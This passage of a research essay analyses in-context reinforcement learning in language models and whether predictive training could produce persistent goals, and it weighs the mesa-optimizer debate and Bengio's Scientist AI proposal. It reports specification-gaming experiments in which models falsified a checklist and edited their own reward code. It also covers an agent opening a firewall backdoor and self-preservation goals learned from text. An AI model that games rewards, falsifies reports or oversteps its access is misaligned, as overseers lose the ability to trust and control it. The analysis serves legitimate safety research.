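| Mirchandani and colleagues | Mainly OpenAI's instruction-following models | Sorting and a request for a higher return |
| Lange and colleagues | PaLM 2, Llama 2 and OpenAI models | Sorting and a request for better fitness |
| Demircan and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, described as trained only to predict text | An instruction to collect points |
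| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Chat models | In some prompts, a hint to balance exploration and reward |
| Monea and colleagues | Instruction-tuned models | Removal of wrong answers |
| *Reward Is Enough* | Mostly post-trained models | An instruction to improve on the best past answers |

The study of Llama 3 70B comes closest to isolating the effect of text prediction. None of these studies ran the same task on a base model and its post-trained version, so they cannot show how much of the ability came from each stage. It is also unclear which stage caused the exploration failures, because post-training might have made the models settle on a choice sooner and experiment less.

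Developers can also train a language model specifically to learn in context. *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) did this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Frozen Lake, a grid in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. A conventional agent generated data on 250 maps, and the researchers shuffled its episodes so they showed no steady improvement. They then trained Llama to estimate the value of each action with DQN, whose target includes the value of the best next action.

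With its weights frozen, the model learned to reach the goal on new maps, and had some success on maps larger than any it had trained on. Training mostly on failed episodes made little difference. These results are consistent with the value-learning experiments on random data.

The size of the improvement is hard to judge because, during the first 20 episodes of each test, the researchers replaced some of the model's actions with random ones and gradually reduced their share to zero. The return would probably have risen somewhat as the random actions disappeared, even without learning. The random actions were necessary, because without them the model settled into poor routes. Even with them, it often walked in loops and never found the goal. The model was trained for reward within an episode, which taught it to use what it had found but did little to teach it to explore for the benefit of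 later episodes.

Training on bandits does not automatically solve this problem either. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) compares language models that imitate UCB with models trained by reinforcement learning. It finds a bias towards exploiting known rewards, and questions whether lower average regret means a model has learned to explore robustly.

### A comparison of training corpora

Experiments with language models cannot show that non-agentic data are enough for in-context reinforcement learning, because human text also includes records of trial and error, advice on how to experiment, and explanations and code for reinforcement learning algorithms. Any of these might help a base model improve at CartPole. The improvement might also come from general pattern completion, which a model could perhaps learn from passive data, but testing a model that is already trained cannot separate these explanations.

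A more informative experiment would train the same architecture from scratch on different corpora with equal numbers of tokens.

| Corpus | What it would help to isolate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | The ability of a standard base model |
| Text without accounts of attempts, errors and corrections | The contribution of recorded improvement |
| Records of random actors in many environments | The contribution of actions that do not depend on reward |
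| Passive processes, with a new rule for each sequence | The contribution of in-context prediction alone |

The corpora should also have similar context lengths, amounts of repetition and numbers of distinct tasks, since these affect in-context learning whatever the source of the data. Filtering the text would be difficult, and the filtered corpus would still be agentic because people chose its words. Comparing the filtered corpus with ordinary text would test how much recorded learning helps. The other two corpora would test whether a model needs data from agents at all.

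The tests could use arbitrary tokens for observations, actions and rewards, as Mirchandani and colleagues did with numbers for CartPole. A model trained on automata could then move the cart by choosing between two tokens, even if it had never received an instruction in English. Each model would attempt the tasks twice, first with only the unsorted record of its own actions and rewards, then with the record sorted and a request for a higher return. If the model trained on passive processes improved in the first test, that would be strong evidence that non-agentic data can suffice for in-context reinforcement learning. If it improved only in the second, it would have learned to continue a pattern from passive data, but the selection for reward would have come from the experimenter.

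Researchers could start from the existing experiments that trained models on cellular automata before text, and test those models after the first stage, before any training on human writing.

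## What the evidence implies for forecasting goal pursuit

Some researchers see in-context reinforcement learning as an early sign that predictive models will come to pursue goals. The inference from training data to goals has five premises:

1. The training data contain next steps that depend on past reward.
2. To predict those steps well, a model has to learn a rule for improving its choices.
3. The rule still works when the rewards are new.
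4. A model that runs the rule is pursuing a goal.
5. The model keeps pursuing that goal when the context does not call for it.

A forecaster who gives each of the five premises 80%, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion 33%. Predictive models could also acquire goals in other ways, such as later training for reward, so the remaining 67% is not the probability that they will lack goals.

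### From recorded rewards to a rule for improving

Learning histories meet the first premise, whereas the records of random actors and of passive dynamics do not. Text meets it in part.

The second premise has weaker support. When a learner improves slowly, a model can predict its next episode almost as well by copying the latest one as by applying a rule for improving, and in simple tasks a fixed shortcut could be enough. The language model that Kwon and colleagues tested gained little extra from true rewards, which also looks more like copying. But the distilled model's success on bandits with reversed payouts is hard to explain unless it learned some rule that uses rewards.

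There is moderate evidence that such rules carry over to new rewards. Evolution Transformer learned from small test functions and then improved robot controllers. But most tests use rewards of the same form as in training. Suppose Dark Room is changed so that every ordinary cell gives a reward of 1 and the goal gives 5. An agent would get a total reward of 20 per episode by staying at the centre and 72 by walking straight to a goal in the corner. A model that has learned to return to wherever a reward appeared would stay near the centre, whereas a more general learner would try other cells.

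### When a learned rule counts as an optimizer

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimizer for a trained model that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the model. They worry that this objective could differ from the training objective, so that the model performs well in training and later competently pursues something else.

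This definition concerns the computation inside a model, so rising returns cannot establish whether the model fits it. For example, a network that calculates UCB's score for each of ten arms and picks the highest is an optimizer in a small way, but one that makes the same choices from memorised responses is not. The definition also covers harmless cases, such as transformers that minimise prediction error in context without preferring any state of the world.

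Goal pursuit is easier to test because it depends only on behaviour. UCB adapts slowly when circumstances change. Suppose arm A has given a reward on 80 of 100 pulls and then stops giving rewards. Its average would take another 300 pulls to fall to 20%, the average of arm B, although UCB's bonus for rarely tried arms would make the algorithm switch to B sooner.

In 2020, AI safety researchers disagreed about what the networks in *RL²* and *Learning to reinforcement learn* implied about mesa-optimizers. Matthew Botvinick, a neuroscientist who co-wrote *Learning to reinforcement learn*, had described learning algorithms emerging spontaneously, and some readers concluded that mesa-optimizers would be common.

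Critics replied that the result followed from basic theory. When an agent does not know which arm is best, any good policy has to depend on past payouts, and reinforcement learning tends to find good policies. They were willing to call this learning but denied that it revealed an internal search, because the network might mostly choose the arm that had paid best recently and occasionally try another at random.

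Defenders answered that the networks' internal activity appeared to track the quantities an ideal Bayesian learner needs, which is more than such a simple rule requires. They also doubted that a network could solve new mazes without something like search. Tracking these quantities is good evidence of inference, but a model can infer its task without searching through plans.

For forecasting, the critics have the better argument. An observation changes a forecast only if rival hypotheses assign it different probabilities. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that trained networks usually contain internal search. If adaptive play in bandit tasks has a probability of 99% under that hypothesis and 98% otherwise, observing it raises their estimate only to 30.2%.

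*Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, also treats such learning as normal. It lists four conditions for a learned reinforcement learning algorithm: observations related to reward, observations related to past actions, a memory, and a range of tasks. Most reinforcement learning meets them. Even a single maze provides a range of tasks if the agent starts from random places.

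A transformer that learns to predict random actors in Dark Room can also meet all four conditions, yet an ideal predictor of those actors never improves its choices. The argument also depends on selection for reward, which reinforcement learning provides but the four conditions do not mention. It therefore does not extend to models that only predict, unless their data or queries select for reward.

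Conjecture considers learned planning the real danger and gives a theoretical reason to expect it. The best policy averages over the tasks that the agent might be facing, as in the mixture formula. A network could approximate this average by sampling a few possible tasks, working out the best action in each, and weighing the results, which would resemble planning. But Conjecture acknowledges that a network could also learn heuristics that approximate the average directly. Fang and Rajan's navigation models are a partial example, since they reached rewards without using information about the locations along the route.

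Algorithm distillation caused a similar disagreement. Some readers concluded that generative models can contain agents, because a transformer trained only to predict learned to act with increasing success. Others replied that the model behaves like a learning agent because learning agents produced all its data, and that the result is no evidence that agents will arise unprompted in other generative models. The two conclusions are compatible, but the control experiments support the second. Models trained on expert episodes mostly failed to improve, and models trained only to predict random actors gained no useful skill.

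### Goals from the context and goals in the weights

A model can pursue a goal that its context supplies without keeping that goal across contexts. A distilled model in Dark Room, for example, has to search for the goal location again whenever an experimenter clears its context. A model that kept a goal across contexts would steer towards the same outcome whatever the context rewarded, and would find another way to reach that outcome if something blocked the first.

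The mixture formula shows how prediction alone could produce a persistent goal. An ideal model of walkers that always find a way to the left wall will also find a way there in every room. It keeps this goal across contexts but cannot do in-context reinforcement learning, because its choices do not respond to reward. A forecast of goal pursuit based only on in-context reinforcement learning would miss this case.

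The context matters more if the recorded walkers disagree. Suppose 90% of them prefer the left wall and 10% the right, and each steps towards its preferred wall 90% of the time and away from it otherwise. Before any moves, the model assigns a 90% probability to the walker preferring the left. One step to the right lowers this to 50%, and a second lowers it to 10%. A common goal is therefore the default, but a little contrary evidence can override it. Goals that nearly all the recorded agents share are the most likely to persist.

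Self-preservation is an obvious candidate for a goal that a model could pick up from human text. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that a language model imitates people who have goals, including goals that the prompt does not mention. A prompt could lead the model to imitate someone who would deceive others to preserve themselves. This is a reasonable concern about base models, but the mixture formula implies that such goals should weaken when the context suggests a different kind of person.

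*Goals Without Authors*, a post from the AI safety organisation LawZero, uses the term "implicit agency" for models that act as though they have goals of their own. It describes a December 2025 report by Alibaba researchers about an AI agent that connected to an outside address and in effect opened a backdoor in the company's firewall. The incident is weak evidence about the effects of prediction alone, because the system was already operating as an agent.

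### Specification gaming in context

Specification gaming means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can discover it by trial and error in context. They used four OpenAI models from 2024 that had been trained to be helpful, harmless and honest.

In one task, a user asks the model to check whether a list of preparations for an expensive experiment is complete. The model has not done some of the items assigned to it. It receives a reward of 1 if it records the list as complete and −1 otherwise. After a low reward, it sees its score, reflects on how to do better, and tries again with the earlier attempts still in its context.

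GPT-4o mini never falsified the record in 10,000 single attempts, but it did so in 2% of runs with repeated attempts and reflection. Repetition alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the true rate per attempt is probably below 0.03% given the 10,000 single attempts, and ten independent attempts would then produce a false record in at most about 0.3% of runs. For the other models, the rate rose from just above zero to as much as 97%. More capable models tended to discover the strategy more often and after fewer attempts.

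These results are evidence that a model's ability to improve in context can extend to rewards its developers would not want it to pursue. The instructions stated that helpful, harmless and honest behaviour would score highest, but the model actually received higher scores for a false report, and many runs ended with one.

However, the goal came from the context, which included a statement that the model was in training, a low reward and a request to improve. Each run stopped at the first success, so the experiment did not test whether the model would continue gaming without such prompts. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the reward from that of the request to reflect. Kwon and colleagues' results with false rewards suggest that this distinction matters.

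In the most extreme task, the model could edit the code that calculated its reward. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the two models tested on this task, never did so through reflection alone.

McKee-Reid and colleagues also tested whether gaming would persist once earlier attempts were no longer in the model's context. They collected successful attempts by GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated the process on harder tasks. They then gave the model single attempts at new tasks, without reflection. The model occasionally edited its own reward function in two of the three runs where the training data had been produced using reflection, but never when the data came from single attempts.

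The comparison is weak because two of the three runs without reflection stopped early for lack of successful examples. Gaming was the only way to earn a high reward in these tasks, so the filter necessarily selected for it. Still, the experiment illustrates how behaviour a model discovers in context can become a tendency in its weights. Fine-tuning used ordinary prediction, and the selection for reward came from keeping only successful attempts.

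### Scientist AI

If goals come mainly from imitating agents and from selection for reward, developers might be able to build a capable predictor that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a design with this aim, called Scientist AI.

The proposal divides agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions available to a system) and goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. By this definition, a classifier trained with the log loss is not goal-directed, but one that artificially gives one class twice as much weight is. A language model that has only learned to predict text is also not goal-directed, though later training can make it so, and a prompt that describes an agent's goals can make it act like an agent.

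Scientist AI, a design proposed by Bengio's team, would have a world model that proposes explanations of the data and an inference machine that estimates the probability of an answer to a question. It would answer each question with no memory of earlier ones. The team notes that feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next question would turn it into an agent. Experiments on in-context reinforcement learning create the same kind of loop when the model is deployed online. A predictor that never receives the results of its own outputs cannot improve by trial and error.

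In an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a critic objected that the paper distinguishes too sharply between agents and predictors, since a model that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a player once someone plays the moves it rates highest. A defender replied that agency is a matter of degree and depends on how much training selects for outcomes in the world. On this view, training a system to raise a company's share price over several years is much more likely to produce a powerful agent than training it on a loss that depends only on its outputs.

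The return-conditioning experiments support both points, because a model that predicts random actors chooses good actions only when someone conditions it on a high return. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a related concern about use, that an answer to "How do we cure cancer?" could include building an AI agent to do it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) argues more formally that the predictor would remain non-agentic. Its design includes contextualization, which converts most text into statements about who said what. If someone writes that they would do anything to avoid being shut down, the model has to explain why the person wrote it instead of learning to continue in the same voice. Contextualization is meant to keep the model from reproducing undesirable behaviour described in its training text. LawZero's *The Case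 for Scientist AI* cites a finding by Anthropic that training on such text makes models more likely to reproduce the behaviour.

The other main part is consequence-invariant training, in which no step favours a predictor because of the effects its predictions have once deployed. The training data stay fixed, and developers cannot choose between saved versions of the model by measuring their effects after release.

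The central theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group of predictors with about the same loss. C limits how much training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

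Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In one example, a safety filter for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 critical moments for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume independence, but the estimate above does, and a real network's errors could be closely related. A learned objective inside the network could cause all of them at once.

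They answer that such an objective would still have to produce a rare pattern of errors, and that training contains no direct signal to favour it. However, the theorem assumes a limit on C, and its guarantee is useful only if that limit is small. Someone who expects training to produce mesa-optimizers would dispute that it is.

Algorithm distillation is a reason for caution about consequence-invariance. It also trains on fixed data with a loss that ignores the effects of the model's actions, yet the trained model seeks reward in context when its predictions are used as actions. Learning a rule for improvement helps the model predict agents that are themselves learning, so training can favour that rule without selecting for consequences. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns harmful departures from honest prediction, but it suggests that contextualization and control over how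 people use the predictions are at least as important as consequence-invariance.

The case for this design is still theoretical. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but do not provide a complete algorithm. They propose training many predictors from different starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. This search could refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim.

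The guarantee also doesn't cover misuse or agents built around the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends independent checks on the whole system. For example, if an agent proposes a software patch, the predictor could estimate the consequences and a separate layer could compare them with safety limits before allowing the patch. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Bengio acknowledged the demand for agents and suggested that non-agentic predictors could help monitor existing agents better in the short term.

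### Forecasts for each kind of training data

The forecasts below assume that a transformer learns only to predict its training records, then acts on its own predictions in a new task. During that task, its weights stay fixed and nobody asks it for a high return.

| Training records | In-context reinforcement learning | Confidence | Goal kept across contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agents | Likely on related tasks, given enough tasks and context | High in small environments, low for very different tasks | Unlikely if the rewarded outcome varied between records (low confidence) |
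| Experts who know the task | Unlikely, because the records lack exploration | High | Likely if all the experts favour one outcome (moderate confidence) |
| Random actors | Very unlikely | High, because theory and experiments agree | Very unlikely (high confidence) |
| Passive dynamics | Very unlikely | Moderate, because direct experiments are missing | Very unlikely (moderate confidence) |
| Improvement without an agent, such as evolutionary search | Likely if the model takes over updates that depend on the score, otherwise unlikely | Moderate, based mainly on Evolution Transformer | Unlikely (low confidence) |
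| Ordinary text | Likely in some tasks, but unreliable | Moderate, because most tests used models with later training | Possible for widespread human drives (low confidence) |

Conditioning on return would change the forecast most for models trained on random actors, since it could make those actors' trajectories sufficient for in-context reinforcement learning. Conditioning alone would not create a goal that persists, because the model would need a request for high return each time. Fine-tuning on highly rewarded outputs is more likely to create one, as the work on specification gaming suggests.

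The forecasts about goals the model keeps depend mainly on the mixture formula. Most of the experiments measured returns, which don't show whether a goal is in the weights or comes from the context.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A small experiment could test many of these forecasts. It would use 10,000 rooms similar to Dark Room, with walls in different places. Researchers would train the same transformer on each of five datasets, with the same rooms, context length and number of steps.

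| Dataset | Source of the movements |
|---|---|
| Learners | Agents that learn to find the reward in each room |
| Copied movements | A learner's movements from a room with the same walls but a different goal |
| Experts | Agents that know the goal from the start |
| Random actors | Agents that choose each move at random |
| Drifting particles | Particles that follow a wind pattern, with a new pattern in each room |

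The copied movements are an important control because they contain the same exploration and repeated routes as the learners' records but no longer respond to the rewards, which the experimenter recalculates for the new goal. For the drifting particles, a number marks visits to one cell but does not affect the motion, and the experimenter treats it as a reward only during the test.

Every model would learn to predict the next cell from earlier cells and rewards. In the test, the model would move to the cell it predicted if that cell was within reach, and otherwise stay put, so even the model trained on drifting particles could act. Half of the training sequences would begin each episode with its total reward, and the other half would begin each episode with a blank. The experimenter could then test the same model with either a blank or a request for a high total reward.

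The test would use 100 new rooms, an empty context and 50 episodes per room. Each dataset would need about ten training runs, because separately trained models can differ. If returns were equally likely to rise or fall in each run, they would rise in all ten about once in a thousand experiments.

After a model found the reward, the experimenter would block its usual route in some rooms and move the reward in others. A model that pursues the reward should find another route or search again, while one that has learned only a fixed route should fail.

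A further test is needed to determine whether a model keeps a goal despite contrary evidence in its context. In a second version of every dataset, a red tile would mark the reward in 90% of rooms. During the test, the tile would earn nothing and the reward would be in an ordinary cell. A model that kept seeking the tile after finding the real reward, and went around new walls to reach it, would be keeping its goal despite that evidence.

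| View | Result in its favour | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting any varied data leads to goal pursuit | With a blank, models of particles or random actors improve and find ways around new walls | Neither model improves |
| Recorded choices must respond to reward | With a blank, the learners' model improves but the model of copied movements does not | Both improve equally |
| Conditioning on return can replace such choices | The random actors' model improves only when asked for a high return | It does not improve even then |
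| Improvement comes from a fixed shortcut | Returns collapse after a change in the walls or the reward | The model adapts to both changes |
| Prediction can produce goals that persist | The model keeps seeking the red tile | It switches to the cell that pays |

The drifting particles would provide the most direct test of non-agentic data. Once the model controls the particles' movements, its training records are equivalent to those of an actor that ignores reward, so an ideal predictor should not improve when the requested return is left blank. If the model improved only when asked for a high return, passive data would be sufficient for improvement in this environment, but the selection for reward would have come from the request. If it improved consistently with the return left blank, training would have produced a form of reward-seeking that accurate prediction does not require, and the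 forecasts for passive data and random actors would have to change.
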